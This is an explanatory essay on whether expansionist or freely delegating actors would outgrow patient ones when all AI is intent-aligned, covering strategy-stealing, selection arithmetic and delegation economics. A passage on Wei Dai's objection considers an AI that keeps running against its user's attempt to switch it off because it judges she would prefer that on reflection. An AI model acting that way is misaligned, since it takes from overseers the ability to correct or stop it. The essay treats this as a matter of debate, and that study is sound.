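# Whether expansionist and freely delegating actors would outcompete patient ones when all AI is intent-aligned

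## The question and the ideas it rests on

AI alignment means getting AI systems to do what the people in charge of them want. Most writing on alignment is about whether this will succeed and what happens if it fails. A smaller body of work covers the case where every AI serves whoever deploys it. The question is then which people, firms and states end up with most of the world's resources, given that some save more than others, supervise their AIs less, or simply want to grow. If one kind of actor steadily gains a larger share, that kind will control the long-run future, whatever everyone else wanted.

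Suppose two people, Anna and Bruno, have equal fortunes and equally capable, fully obedient AI systems. Anna approves every major decision herself and spends most of the returns on people alive now, through clinics, school meals and support for her own family. Bruno lets his AI choose the investments and set the strategy, approves almost nothing himself, and reinvests all the returns. After some decades, with neither AI malfunctioning, Bruno is much richer than Anna. If money buys influence, he also has more say over laws, land and future technology. The question is whether the gap keeps widening or something stops it.

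### Whose wishes the AI serves

Anna and Bruno are *principals*, meaning that an AI acts on their behalf. A principal can be a person, firm or state. Their systems are *intent-aligned*. The usual definition comes from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who wrote in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018) that an AI is aligned with an operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants it to do. He called this property "intent alignment" on the podcast AXRP (2021). The definition concerns the AI's motive, not its competence, so an assistant who mistakenly buys apples for someone who prefers oranges is still aligned.

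The definition also leaves open how often an AI should check in. Christiano says an aligned AI decides whether to ask by weighing how much the decision matters to the operator, how sure it already is, and how annoying the question would be. So Bruno's AI, which hardly ever asks because Bruno dislikes questions, can be as aligned as Anna's.

*Narrow* alignment means serving a principal's wishes, while *ambitious* alignment would mean serving what is good, whatever the principal wants. The two can differ greatly because, as Dale and Saad point out in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, sociopaths and sadists have preferences too. Researchers use "alignment" for both projects and for others. In *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) find that some researchers measure an AI against its developers' intentions, some measure it against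 an outside social standard, and some mainly want to avoid an AI takeover. By the social standard, a recommender system that maximises clicks exactly as its designers wished can still count as misaligned.

Christiano's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning* uses the same two adjectives for a different contrast, between an AI that learns a person's very long-term preferences and one that learns only the subgoals the person is pursuing now, such as making an appointment for Tuesday. Both kinds serve the user. One argument in the essay also applies to Anna and Bruno. Acquiring resources and staying in effective control of one's AI are themselves subgoals, and an AI could pursue them with all its ingenuity, so a principal who has not worked out what they ultimately want need not fall behind for that reason alone.

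The question of who outcompetes whom is about narrow alignment. If every AI were ambitiously aligned, they would all be working towards the same good ends, and it would matter much less whose fortune grew fastest. What counts as alignment also needs to be settled in advance. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that alignment should be judged against intentions fixed beforehand, not reconstructed from how things turned out. If Bruno's heirs own nearly everything in five hundred years, plenty of people may regret it, but their regret is not evidence that anybody's AI was misaligned.

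### Human values without human labour

A familiar worry about advanced AI is that people will become useless as workers. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith accepts that, at least once technology has advanced as far as it can, a biological human is unlikely to be the most efficient means of doing almost any job. But he distinguishes between labour, the values that direct it, and the things valued. In Anna's case, the AI supplies the labour, the values are hers, and the things valued are healthy patients and children who have had lunch.

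At present, one person usually combines all of this. A baker, for example, works for her own purposes, to feed herself and her family. But these roles can be separated, as they have been for centuries in the case of rich heirs who don't work. An AI could earn, negotiate and defend on Anna's behalf with the full efficiency of a machine, then give her the proceeds. Her values would compete through the AI's labour, so her own inability to do useful work would not put them at a disadvantage.

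That argument holds only if Anna keeps owning the AI and what it earns. It is also weak in the case as described, because approving decisions is labour. If every major decision waits for Anna, production again depends on the work of a slow biological human. The uncompetitiveness of human labour can then disadvantage human values after all, in proportion to how much of the supervising people insist on doing themselves.

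Values can also put an actor at a competitive disadvantage because of their content. Carlsmith distinguishes this from the disadvantage that comes from the difficulty of pointing an AI at a goal. Universal intent alignment removes only the second. Anna's goal involves school meals, which do not compound, even if the children grow up to work for her, because human labour is assumed to no longer earn much. Carlsmith finds the clean split between values and labour strange and is not certain that it holds, but without something like it, Anna and Bruno would both lose to the AIs.

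### Traits that people run together

Bruno differs from Anna in several ways. *Broad delegation* means letting AI systems take most decisions, including strategic ones, without human review. Fast growth, meaning a rapid rise in the actor's resources, is a result, while valuing expansion is a motive. An *expansionist actor* puts gaining resources, numbers or territory ahead of most other uses of what it has. A *power maximiser* is the extreme case, an actor that wants only growth, for its own sake.

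An actor can have any one of these traits without the others. A charity could delegate every decision to an AI told to give away its whole endowment within five years, which is total delegation and no growth. A state investment fund that required a committee to approve every purchase could save nine tenths of its income and outgrow almost everybody. A conqueror who loves territory may ruin himself acquiring it. The distinctions matter because growth is the only one of these traits that directly changes an actor's share. Delegation and the love of expansion matter to the extent that they raise growth, and whether they do is a question to investigate.

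"Patient" is similarly ambiguous. A *patient actor* gives later outcomes nearly as much weight as present ones, and so saves more. A *reflective actor* delays irreversible choices until it has thought about what it values. People would ordinarily call both careful, but the two traits can have opposite effects on growth. Patience can increase growth by raising saving. Reflection may not slow growth if the choices can wait, but may slow it a great deal if a rival takes the opportunity first.

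In these terms, Anna is cautious but impatient, because she supervises closely and spends now. Bruno reinvests, just as a patient philanthropist would if she planned to build far more clinics a century later. Unlike a power maximiser, a patient Bruno would have a date in mind for spending the money, but for a very long time nobody could tell from his accounts which he was.

### What selection requires

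*Selection* is a change in the mix of actors because some kinds grow or survive better than others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* sets out the best-known list of its conditions, from the biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals vary, the variants differ in how well they survive and reproduce, and parents pass these differences on. The equivalent conditions for principals are that they run their affairs in different ways, that the differences last, and that the differences affect growth. Principals don't have to reproduce. The encyclopedia entry cites one reformulation of Lewontin's conditions that drops reproduction, and for this argument a firm that doubles in size is much like a family that doubles in number.

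One objection to Lewontin is that even if two variants leave the same average number of offspring, the mix will shift if one breeds twice as fast. Similarly, Anna and Bruno could make the same profit on every venture and still grow at different rates because one of them starts the next venture sooner. This is the simplest reason to think that waiting for Anna's signature matters.

Historically, persistence has been the condition least well met. Guive Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, gives death as a major reason, because people's successors disagree with them. AI systems need not age, their owners can copy them, and if their goals drift, someone can reset them to an earlier state. *AGI and lock in* argues that artificial general intelligence would make it feasible to preserve detailed values perfectly and to pursue them for millions of years, plausibly trillions. Forethought's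 *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* adds that people may be able to edit their own preferences and make them unshakeable. These are claims about what will be possible, and Bruno might not want to freeze his habits. Persistence would give selection more time to work, but it would also protect Anna's values from drift just as well as his.

The arithmetic is short. Write $s_i$ for actor $i$'s share of all resources and $g_i$ for the rate at which its resources grow. Then

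$$\frac{ds_i}{dt} = s_i\,(g_i - \bar g), \qquad \bar g = \sum_j s_j g_j .$$

Here $\bar g$ is the average growth rate, weighted by share. The equation follows because a share is the actor's resources divided by the total, so its growth rate is the actor's growth rate minus the total's, and the total grows at $\bar g$. Biologists call this the replicator equation. An actor that grows more slowly than average loses share even if its resources are growing.

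Suppose Bruno and Anna start with equal wealth, and his grows at 4% a year while hers grows at 3%, compounded continuously. Their combined wealth grows at 3.5% at first, so Bruno's share of it initially rises by a quarter of a percentage point a year. The ratio of his wealth to hers grows at 1% a year, as $e^{0.01t}$.

| Years | Bruno's wealth ÷ Anna's | Bruno's share | Anna's wealth ÷ her wealth at the start |
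|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 1 |
| 100 | 2.7 | 73% | 20 |
| 200 | 7.4 | 88% | 400 |
| 500 | 148 | 99.3% | 3.3 million |

After a century, Anna has twenty times what she began with, and if all she wants is clinics, she can build twenty times as many. But her share of the total has shrunk, which matters for things in fixed supply, such as land, votes on a board, and influence over how the world runs.

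The effect of a gap in growth rates depends on its size multiplied by time, so a ten-point gap would do in fifty years what a one-point gap does in five hundred. Starting shares matter too. With a one-point gap, a fast grower who began with 1% of everything would need about 460 years to reach half.

The last column of the table is also a reason for suspicion, because it requires growth rates to stay constant for five centuries. If growth stopped for both of them at the same moment, their shares would stop changing. Anna might also start investing the way Bruno does, which is roughly the response that the "strategy-stealing assumption" describes.

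Bruno's lead in growth rate might also shrink because he is winning. The AI researcher Millidge, in *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* (December 2025), points out that plankton compete fiercely in an ocean that is much the same everywhere, yet no single species has taken over. When one species spreads, the others gain more by specialising against it, and its advantage falls. Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection, and Millidge likens it to a coalition forming against whoever is ahead. If Bruno's one-point lead shrank as his share grew and vanished at 80%, the shares would settle at 80 to 20. So the equation implies that the fastest grower takes everything only if the gap in growth rates lasts. Plankton are weaker evidence on whether anything Anna cares about would survive, since an ocean full of different fast growers would also be diverse.

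### Contests everyone would end, and contests someone is winning

Carlsmith distinguishes two problems that people often call "competition". *Negative-sum competition* leaves every participant worse off than an available agreement would. In an arms race, the standard example, two states might each spend 20% of their income on weapons and end up as evenly matched as they would have been at 2%. Both would sign a treaty if they could trust each other to keep it, though reaching one may be very hard.

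Selection between values works differently. Bruno's rise destroys nothing, and Anna gets richer every year of it. A treaty to slow Bruno down would therefore prevent no waste, and it would take away what he wants. A power maximiser would sign an agreement that let it grow faster, but not one that made it grow less. Appealing to a shared interest in stopping would fail because the winner has no such interest.

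Carlsmith is fairly hopeful that better technology will help rivals make credible commitments and so escape many negative-sum contests. That hope does not extend to selection, where the usual proposal is to stop certain competitors from arising or growing, and giving somebody the power to do that is dangerous. Real cases can contain both problems, such as an arms race that is wasteful for one state while its rival simply likes having weapons.

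### Evolutionary futures

Assadi uses the term *evolutionary future* for one in which uncontrolled competition between actors pushes the world somewhere that "almost no one would have chosen". His historical example is farming. Farmers got more food from a given piece of land than hunter-gatherers did, so they could support larger populations and tended to win when the two fought over territory. Over thousands of years the hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and more diseased than the people they replaced. Jared Diamond called the change the worst mistake in human history, but Assadi replies that it was not really a mistake, since no one chose it. He offers this only as a plausible reading of the evidence, noting in an interview, Hear This Idea's *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, that there are no memoirs from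 the period explaining why people started farming.

The definition excludes a compromise that leaves everybody a little dissatisfied, because the parties chose it, and competition that someone set up on purpose, like a market or an election. An evolutionary future need not be bad. The test is what people would have chosen beforehand. On Hear This Idea, Assadi says he expects the inhabitants of almost any future to find it reasonable, which is unsurprising if competition has shaped their preferences. In an extreme case he takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, digital minds lose conscious experience because it does not help them compete. Assadi thinks a world government, strong coordination or a strong advantage for defenders could each in principle prevent such an outcome.

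If Bruno started with half of the world's resources and came to own nearly all of them, the result would probably not be an evolutionary future, because the holder of half the resources would have chosen it. If he started with 1% and people like Anna held the other 99%, he would still end up with nearly everything under the same equation, given enough time, but almost no one at the start would have chosen that result.

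## Why a patient actor might keep pace by copying its rivals

Other people could copy the behavior that gives Bruno his growth rate. Clara, a philanthropist, wants clinics as much as Anna does but would be happy to build them a century from now. She can let her AI choose investments with almost no approval from her, and reinvest all the returns. Her wealth then grows at 4% a year, like Bruno's, so she keeps pace with him until she starts building. People who write about AI call this *strategy-stealing*. The *strategy-stealing assumption* is roughly that whatever one group does to gain influence, a group of similar size with other values can always do something equivalent. If that is true, expansionists have no lasting edge over anyone patient enough to imitate them. Most of the proposed mechanisms of displacement are ways the assumption could be false.

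### From board games to coalitions

The name comes from combinatorial game theory, the study of two-player games without chance or hidden information. The standard example is Hex, in which Red and Blue take turns colouring hexagons on a symmetric board. Red tries to connect the top to the bottom, and Blue the left to the right. Once the board is full, exactly one of them has succeeded, so there are no draws.

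The mathematician John Nash proved that whoever moves first in Hex can always win. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could colour any hexagon and then follow that strategy as if moving second. An extra hexagon never hurts, so both players would win, which is impossible. The second player therefore has no winning strategy, and since draws can't happen, the first player must have one.

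This proof doesn't involve watching an opponent and imitating them, and it gives no hint of what the winning strategy is. *Strategy-Stealing is Non-Constructive* (Bodwin and Grossman, 2019) proves that, for a general class of games that includes Hex, finding a winning move is PSPACE-hard even when an argument like Nash's guarantees that one exists. That makes the task at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the problem's size, and computer scientists expect that no fast method exists for the worst cases. Particular games in the class can still be easy. Clara might likewise be unable to find a plan as good as Bruno's, even if one exists.

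Hex has one winner, whereas Clara cares about shares. The AI researcher Jessica Taylor proved a result closer to her situation in *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games*. Each of $n$ players chooses an action, and player $i$ receives a share $s_i$ of some total, with

$$s_i \ge 0, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i = 1 .$$

The shares may also depend on some unknown fact about the world. The game is symmetric, meaning that if two players swap actions, they swap shares. Taylor's theorem applies to a coalition that has at least $(k-1)/k$ of the players, for a whole number $k$ above 1, and knows how the other players choose their actions. Such a coalition can expect at least $(k-1)/k$ of the total, whatever the unknown fact turns out to be.

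To illustrate the proof, suppose there are 400 players, and four of them form a team against the rest. The other 396 divide into 99 teams of four, and each team chooses its actions by the same method as the opposing four, including any random choices. All 100 teams are then using the same method in a game whose rules are the same for every player, so each team expects 1% of the total, and the coalition of 396 expects 99%.

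A small conspiracy can keep secrets more easily than a large one, but Taylor points out that this doesn't stop the majority from copying its opponents, because its members also need to share secrets only within their own team of four.

The guarantee only gives the large coalition its proportional share, which Taylor agrees is unsurprising, and a thinner majority may get less. A commenter on her post noted that coalitions of nearly two thirds of the players sometimes can't get more than half. For example, suppose five players each put a dollar in a pot and pick red or blue, and those who pick the less popular colour share the pot. If two allies always pick different colours, exactly one of them wins. The other three do best by splitting two and one between the colours, which earns them half the pot although they are 60% of the players.

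The theorem's guarantee covers patient actors only if they start with most of the resources. In another of Taylor's games, everyone names a number, and those who named the most popular one split the whole prize. A majority that secretly agrees on a random number takes nearly all of it.

It also assumes that players can copy one another's actions. Taylor calls this a major problem because the right action in the real world depends on the actor's situation. If Bruno buys the only deep harbour on a coast, Clara can't buy it as well. She would have to copy the rule behind the purchase, perhaps "find the cheapest bottleneck near you and buy it". Taylor says it isn't obvious how to infer such a rule from another agent's behaviour.

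### Christiano's argument, step by step

In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), Christiano imagined a world in which unaligned AI controls 1% of resources and humans control 99%. If the humans divide into 99 groups, each as good at gaining influence as the AI, then by Taylor's symmetry argument they should end up with 99% of the influence. This requires every strategy the AI could use to affect the long-run future to have an analogue that gives a similarly sized group of humans about as much *flexible influence*, meaning resources or power whose use they can decide later. A power maximiser with 1% of the world's wealth and an obedient AI could take the unaligned AI's place in the argument.

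Christiano's argument starts from the view that the long-run future depends on some combination of how much influence each set of preferences has and which outcomes are possible at all. He thinks present decisions barely change what is possible. Colonising space sooner would bring more resources within reach, but the gain in time would be only decades, while astronomical events take millions of millennia. So, extinction aside, people can mainly change how much weight each group's preferences carry. He also expects groups with different preferences to reach efficient outcomes eventually, because otherwise there would be some change they all preferred. Wei Dai, a computer engineer and persistent critic of the argument, replied in the comments that coordination might be hard even in the long run, especially across cosmic distances.

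The next premise is that weight comes mostly from resources. Copying is most plausible for resources, since Clara's AI can do exactly what Bruno's does and pay the money into her account. Other sources of influence are harder to copy. Christiano's example is a parliament whose obscure rules allow manoeuvres that favour one set of values. People with other values can't use those manoeuvres, so their best protection may be to keep the option of setting up a different parliament.

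The argument also assumes that resources are worth having before anyone has decided what to do with them. Christiano had defended this earlier, in a passage that Taylor quotes in *Pursuing convergent instrumental subgoals on the user's behalf*, arguing that many different values share subgoals such as acquiring resources. The assumption could fail if the copied plan used up something Clara later turned out to want. For example, if she copies Bruno by felling old forests to grow, she may discover too late that she cared about forests. Wei Dai raised a version of this worry and then withdrew it, because Christiano expected people to work out what they want within perhaps a thousand years, before they had used most of the universe's resources.

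Finally, it must be possible to turn a good plan for any long-run goal into a good plan for flexible influence. Christiano told Wei Dai that this is the real content of the assumption. He imagines an aligned AI using whatever procedure its rival used to find a plan, rather than watching the rival and imitating it. Even if the AI understood nothing about its user, it should do at least as well as it would by looking for a strategy that helps with many different long-term goals. This also makes the warning from Hex less serious, because Clara only needs a plan as good as Bruno's, not a perfect one, and her AI can search as well as his.

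An actor may be unable to copy a rival whose strategy depends on belonging to a larger group. Suppose Bruno does business only with people who share his love of expansion. If philanthropists are at least as common as expansionists, Clara can copy him by favouring philanthropists and lose nothing by it. If philanthropists are rare, she will run out of partners while he doesn't. Christiano concludes that a majority can copy a minority's strategy of this kind but not the other way round. The majority can do so because a large group can always act like many small ones, as in Taylor's proof.

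### One name for several claims

Researchers have since used "strategy-stealing" to mean different things. *Disentangling Perspectives On Strategy-Stealing in AI Safety* (2021) tries to sort out these uses and finds that the theorem about board games almost never applies directly to the situations people have in mind. Christiano's world, for example, has many actors moving at once, and they can gain or lose together. According to the post, Taylor's theorems probably do little to support his assumption either, because their conditions are so specific. It recommends keeping strategy-stealing as an aid to intuition about competition.

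Wei Dai had already complained about the word "assumption". In his comments, he distinguished between the claim that people can capture a similar amount of influence, the stronger claim that this would lead to a good outcome, and the advice that researchers should try to make the first claim true. Christiano agreed that the research goal needed a better name.

Some researchers mean a property of a single AI, namely that it would be equally good at pursuing any goal its users might give it. This is the most important distinction for the contest between Bruno and Clara. If AI systems have the property, Clara's AI will serve her as skilfully as Bruno's serves him, but it doesn't follow that wanting clinics is as likely to make someone rich as wanting expansion. Intent alignment alone doesn't guarantee the property, because it concerns an AI's motive. An AI might try just as hard for Clara and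 do worse if her goals were harder to measure than his.

### Eleven ways it could fail

Christiano listed eleven ways the assumption could fail. He was writing about unaligned AI, so some of them change when every AI is intent-aligned and all the rivals are human principals. The table assumes that every side has equally capable AI, and it starts with the failures that disappear or shrink.

| Failure | How it breaks copying | Between human principals with aligned AI | Christiano's judgement |
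|---|---|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | AI works well only for goals its builders didn't choose | Disappears | The most important failure |
| Human fragility | Rivals endanger the people whose wishes an AI serves | Shrinks, since every side has people to protect | Extreme precautions would work and almost certainly won't be needed |
| Drift between generations | Heirs want something else | Shrinks if AI can preserve values | About a tenth as worrying as other value drift |
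| Simulations | Some influence may run through simulated civilisations | Unclear | Doesn't obviously break copying |
| Vulnerability to persuasion | Rivals change what a principal wants | Remains | Potentially a huge liability; isolation is a costly defence |
| Uneven persuasion | Some values spread more easily | Remains | More important than fragility |
| Institutions | Organisations with some values work better than others | Remains | A real problem, less serious than AI alignment |
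| Unity | Actors with simple, explicit values combine more easily | Remains, perhaps weaker | Probably not a big problem |
| Bargaining | A minority makes threats that a majority can't copy | Remains | No strong view; could be a big deal |
| Recklessness | Some actors don't mind risking everything | Remains | Not a big deal |
| Other preferences | People spend on the present or have scruples | Remains | Probably small, without much confidence |

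Seven of the eleven ways Christiano thought the strategy-stealing assumption could fail still apply when all AI is intent-aligned, but the one he considered most important does not. The assumption is therefore considerably more likely to hold here than in the world he was writing about. His other judgements need some care when applied to this case, because he made them by comparison with unaligned AI.

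Christiano says he would worry more about institutions if AI alignment weren't an issue. Large groups of people might work best when they optimise something like a short-term metric, which would give an advantage to whoever cares about such metrics. He is fairly relaxed about this because a company of 10,000 people gets most of its power from an alliance with its employees and shareholders, and uses most of its influence to pay their wages and dividends. His argument would still apply to a company staffed by AI, but less strongly, because the company would have shareholders to satisfy but no employees.

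Even if Clara invests perfectly, she could lose ground if her values are harder to spread than her rivals'. Christiano imagines that people are easier to win over to a simple ideology, such as maximising the complexity of the universe, than to subtler values. Converts bring their resources with them, so someone with a simple ideology could grow by winning converts in a way that someone with subtler values could not copy. He considers this difference in persuasiveness more important than any particular person's vulnerability to manipulation, partly because it matters before powerful AI exists.

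Simple values might also make alliances easier. Two power maximisers who wanted growth as such, no matter whose, could merge their fortunes without arguing about how to spend them, while two philanthropists might argue for years. In Christiano's version of the argument, unaligned AIs with 1% of resources form a very efficient coalition, and humans fail to form 99 others to match it. He thinks people have decent remedies, such as holding a lottery that gives one winner control of the pooled resources, dividing the proceeds first and negotiating about their use later, or letting members vote to forbid certain uses. Many of these work better among people who trust one another and want roughly similar things. He thinks it relatively unlikely that differences of this kind between groups of humans would become a major force.

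Christiano gives two reasons not to worry about values drifting between generations. He expected machines to be making most decisions within 60 years, which would make handing control to the next generation optional, suggesting that values can last. His main reason is that he sympathises with future generations and suspects they may be wiser than he is, but this won't reassure anyone who minds if those generations change course.

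The failure closest to Anna's case is that people care about things other than long-run influence. Christiano imagines an actor with 1% of resources who devotes all of them to the future, while the holders of the other 99% devote a tenth of theirs. The small actor's 1% then competes with 9.9%, so it ends up with about 9% of the influence, which Christiano rounds to 10%. He calls this a one-time advantage and adds that the majority might take back the lost influence, for example by taxing savers.

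Whether someone's share of wealth falls only once or every year depends on how they spend. If Anna puts a tenth of her fortune into a fund that her AI runs as Bruno's AI would, and spends the rest on clinics today, the fund grows as fast as his wealth does. She then has about 9% of their combined wealth and keeps that share for as long as she leaves the fund alone. But if she keeps everything in one account and spends part of the returns every year, her wealth grows more slowly and her share shrinks every year. Christiano's approximation, which counts only the part of each person's preferences that concerns the long term, fits the separate fund much better than the single account. Clara doesn't have to make this choice, because everything she wants can wait.

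### Wei Dai's objection

Wei Dai's main objection was that obedience itself might prevent an AI from copying. Suppose Clara tells her AI not to bother with water rights because she can't see the use of them, and Bruno's AI buys them all. Wei Dai argued that human users make many mistakes that an ideal strategist would avoid. A *corrigible* AI, here meaning one that defers to the user's short-term preferences, will go along with those mistakes and do much worse than an AI that understands the user's goals and makes long-term plans. Rivals can also exploit the mistakes. Users often fail to understand a complicated strategy, and then they can't approve copying it.

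Christiano replied that by a short-term preference he meant something more like "make me money, and make sure I stay in control of it" than "start a car company". Wei Dai answered that Christiano's earlier essays had described far narrower preferences, such as scheduling an appointment for Tuesday. He suspected that Christiano used "short-term" narrowly when arguing that the AI would be safe and broadly when arguing that it could compete.

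Christiano answered that the narrow designs were only components for training. The AI that people used would learn from a still smarter AI, and its estimates of what resources are worth would reflect everything the competition knew. It would serve the user's *preferences on reflection*, meaning roughly what she would want after thinking under ideal conditions. He argued that some preferences make sense only when understood this way. Clara wants to stay in control of her affairs, but she may not be able to tell whether she is, so an AI that satisfied only her present impression could leave her with nothing. By the same reasoning, an AI that knows water rights will matter should find a way to get them, because she would want that if she understood.

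This answers the objection as far as competitiveness goes, but it raises other problems. Wei Dai asked what would happen if Clara tried to switch the AI off and it concluded that, on reflection, she would prefer it to keep running. Christiano granted that satisfying someone's reflective preferences is different from being corrigible. He thought a well-informed AI that chose not to defer should be right on average, but that people might want to enforce corrigibility in every case for robustness. If they did, some of the competitive disadvantage would presumably return. Wei Dai also pointed out that the AI would have to learn the right way to reflect and start from an accurate model of the right person, and he saw no argument that either was easy.

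One of his examples, which went unanswered, is a chess game against a superhuman AI. The player may know that the opponent is getting the better position, but all she can do is hand every move to an AI of her own that plays directly to win. Christiano had argued that a user who understands that rivals are gathering more useful resources will want her AI to gather them too, but the chess player understands that her opponent is gaining an advantage and still has to give up choosing the moves.

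Even if all AI is intent-aligned, an AI trying to do what Clara wants could either follow her present instructions or act on conclusions she hasn't reached yet. In the first case it inherits her mistakes, and in the second it makes strategic decisions for her, which comes close to broad delegation. So Christiano's reply shows how a patient actor could keep up with Bruno, but mainly by supervising as little as Bruno does. It is much less useful to someone who, like Anna, insists on understanding each major decision before approving it.

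### Christiano's verdict

Christiano doesn't think the assumption is strictly true, but he calls it "a good enough approximation" to act on while studying how it might fail. In a poll attached to the essay, 18 of the 23 readers who put a probability on that judgment gave it less than 50%. However, they were considering competition with unaligned AI, so their doubts may include a failure that wouldn't occur if all AI were intent-aligned.

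He also thinks that instead of copying its rivals, a large coalition could use its majority to stop a minority from doing something bad. If people like Clara and Anna held 99% of all resources, they could tax a power maximiser's savings or forbid its purchases, and it could not do the same to them. They would have to agree to act while they still held the majority.

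## What an actor gains and risks by letting AI decide without asking

Clara kept pace with Bruno partly by letting her AI act without her approval. Suppose Anna stops spending her returns and invests as Bruno does, but keeps approving what her AI does. She may still fall behind, because approvals take time and, in some markets, a rival who knows she can overrule her AI will compete harder against her. But broad delegation also has a downside, because Bruno's AI makes mistakes that approvals like Anna's would catch.

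### The review bottleneck

Suppose an AI takes 0.6 minutes to make a decision, a person takes 6 minutes to review one, and the AI waits for the verdict before moving on. If Anna reviews a fraction $r$ of the decisions, the number she gets through in an hour is

$$N(r) = \frac{60}{0.6 + 6r}.$$

| Share of decisions reviewed | Decisions per hour | Decisions per hour if the AI were ten times faster |
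|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9 | 10 |
| 50% | 17 | 20 |
| 20% | 33 | 48 |
| 5% | 67 | 167 |
| 1% | 91 | 500 |
| 0% | 100 | 1,000 |

Reviewing only every second decision barely raises Anna's rate. Cutting review to 5% raises it from 9 to 67, which is 63% of what she would gain by giving up review altogether, and puts her closer to Bruno's rate than to her old one. But she has to pick the decisions most likely to be wrong, because a random 5% sample would miss nearly all the mistakes.

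The last column shows the effect of making the AI ten times faster. With full review, this adds less than one decision an hour, because Anna's reading already takes up 91% of the time. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law: speeding up one step of a process helps less as the other steps take up more of the total time. Reviewing 5% of decisions, which captured most of the gain with the slower AI, now captures only about 16% of it. To stay at two thirds of full speed, Anna would have to cut review to 0.5%, and she would still make the same three or four checks in the same 20 minutes of every hour. A person can therefore keep doing the same amount of supervision with the same proportional loss of speed as AI gets faster, but it covers a shrinking share of what the AI does.

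The arithmetic exaggerates the lost volume because it assumes the AI is idle while Anna reads. If the AI can work on something else in the meantime, she can review ten of its hundred decisions an hour without reducing the total. Ten reviewers could cover all hundred, at the cost of their wages. Extra reviewers don't help when each decision depends on the one before, or when the opportunity disappears within the six minutes a review takes.

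Deciding faster also adds little to growth when ventures take far longer to carry out than to approve. If Bruno's ventures each take a year to return 4%, and Anna's approval delays hers by six minutes, they will grow at almost the same rate. Her approvals would have to add four months to every venture to cut her annual growth from 4% to 3%. That could happen if she insisted on understanding complicated plans in full, or if a committee had to meet. Otherwise, deciding faster matters mainly where decisions take up much of the cycle, as in trading, cyber defence and perhaps research. It would matter more widely if AI also shortened the building, shipping and testing that take up most of a venture's time.

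### An agent who will not back down

Delegation can also benefit an actor by changing how others behave. The economist Thomas Schelling observed that someone can make a threat credible by handing the decision to an agent known to enjoy carrying it out. Vickers (1985), in *Delegation and the theory of the firm*, applied the idea to business. Suppose a firm is considering entering a market that another firm has to itself. The incumbent would lose money by starting a price war after the newcomer arrived, so the newcomer expects no price war and enters. But if the incumbent is run by a manager who cares more about beating rivals than about profit, the newcomer stays out, and the incumbent earns more than it would have under a profit-maximiser.

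The same thing can happen when two firms are already competing. Suppose Bruno and a rival make the same product, and each decides how much to produce. The highest price anyone would pay is $60 above the cost of making a unit, and every unit that either firm sells lowers the price by $1. If both owners maximise profit, each makes 20 units and earns $20 on each, for a profit of $400. Neither could earn more by changing its output while the other's stayed the same.

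Now suppose Bruno publicly hands the decision to an agent and tells it to treat every unit sold as worth $15 more than the profit it brings in. The rival can see that this agent will produce a lot whatever happens, so its best response is to cut back to 15 units. The agent makes 30. The margin falls to $15, and Bruno earns $450 while the rival earns $225. If the rival also appoints an aggressive agent, each owner does best by setting the bonus at $12 a unit. Each firm then makes 24 units at a margin of $12 and earns $288.

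Dividing these profits by the square of the $60 gap gives figures that hold for any such market with straight-line demand and equal, constant costs. Each entry is the profit of the firm on the left.

| | Rival decides for itself | Rival delegates |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm decides for itself** | 0.111 | 0.0625 |
| **Firm delegates** | 0.125 | 0.08 |

Each owner earns more by delegating, both when the rival doesn't delegate (0.125 rather than 0.111) and when it does (0.08 rather than 0.0625). Both therefore delegate, and each earns 28% less than if neither had. The competition is negative-sum for the two firms, although their customers pay a lower price.

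In the model, if Anna refuses to delegate while Bruno does, he earns twice as much as she does every year. If she copies him, they are equal again, though poorer. So the mechanism displaces people who refuse to delegate, but it gives no delegator an advantage over another, whatever they want the money for.

It also needs a binding commitment. Once the rival has settled on 15 units, Bruno's most profitable output is 22.5 units, which would bring in about $506 instead of $450. He would like to overrule his agent, but a rival who expected him to do so would never have cut back. This is a problem for an intent-aligned AI, because what Bruno wants changes once the rival has cut back. He would have to ask in advance for an AI that ignores his later change of mind, and his rivals would have to be able to verify that he had done so.

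Aggression isn't always the right instruction, either. Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, found that when firms compete on quantity, owners reward managers for producing beyond the point that maximises profit, but when firms selling different products compete on price, owners make managers less eager to sell. Uncertainty about costs also shrinks the distortion in the quantity-setting case. Vetter (2017), in *Delegation and Incentives under Evolutionarily Stable Conjectures*, showed that the loss from mutual delegation can turn into a gain if firms hold the beliefs about rivals' reactions that would survive selection. Commitment is thus a weaker general reason than speed to expect delegators to win, because its effect depends on the kind of market and on what rivals can see.

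### Tools and agents

People were debating whether AI should act or only advise long before they could delegate much to it. In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that advanced AI could remain a *tool*, like Google Maps, which works out possible routes, shows the best one, and lets the driver decide whether to take it. An *agent* would work out the best action and then carry it out.

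The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, replied that tool AIs would lose out to agent AIs. The argument is partly economic: people want to be at their destination rather than to have excellent directions, and a person in the loop limits how fast everything else can go. If human oversight accounts for half the delay in a trading system, better software can at most double the system's speed. Gwern acknowledged that taking people out of the loop also makes failures expensive. Gwern found the famous disaster at the trading firm Knight Capital unsurprising, because firms that trade at such speeds can't keep enough humans in the loop to stop the losses quickly.

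Gwern's chess example concerns accuracy rather than speed. In "advanced chess", a person and a program play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to check for blunders. Later, the program suggested moves and the person picked among them. From around 2007, human errors, including clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided games, and people limited themselves to preparing openings. If investment or strategy changed in the same way, Anna's approvals would eventually make her decisions worse as well as slower.

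The other half of the argument is that agents will be more intelligent. A system learns faster if it can choose which data to study, which experiment to run and how long to think, and these choices are all actions. An agent can also always decline to act, so it should never do worse than a tool, though Gwern adds that it needs enough experience to learn when to hold back.

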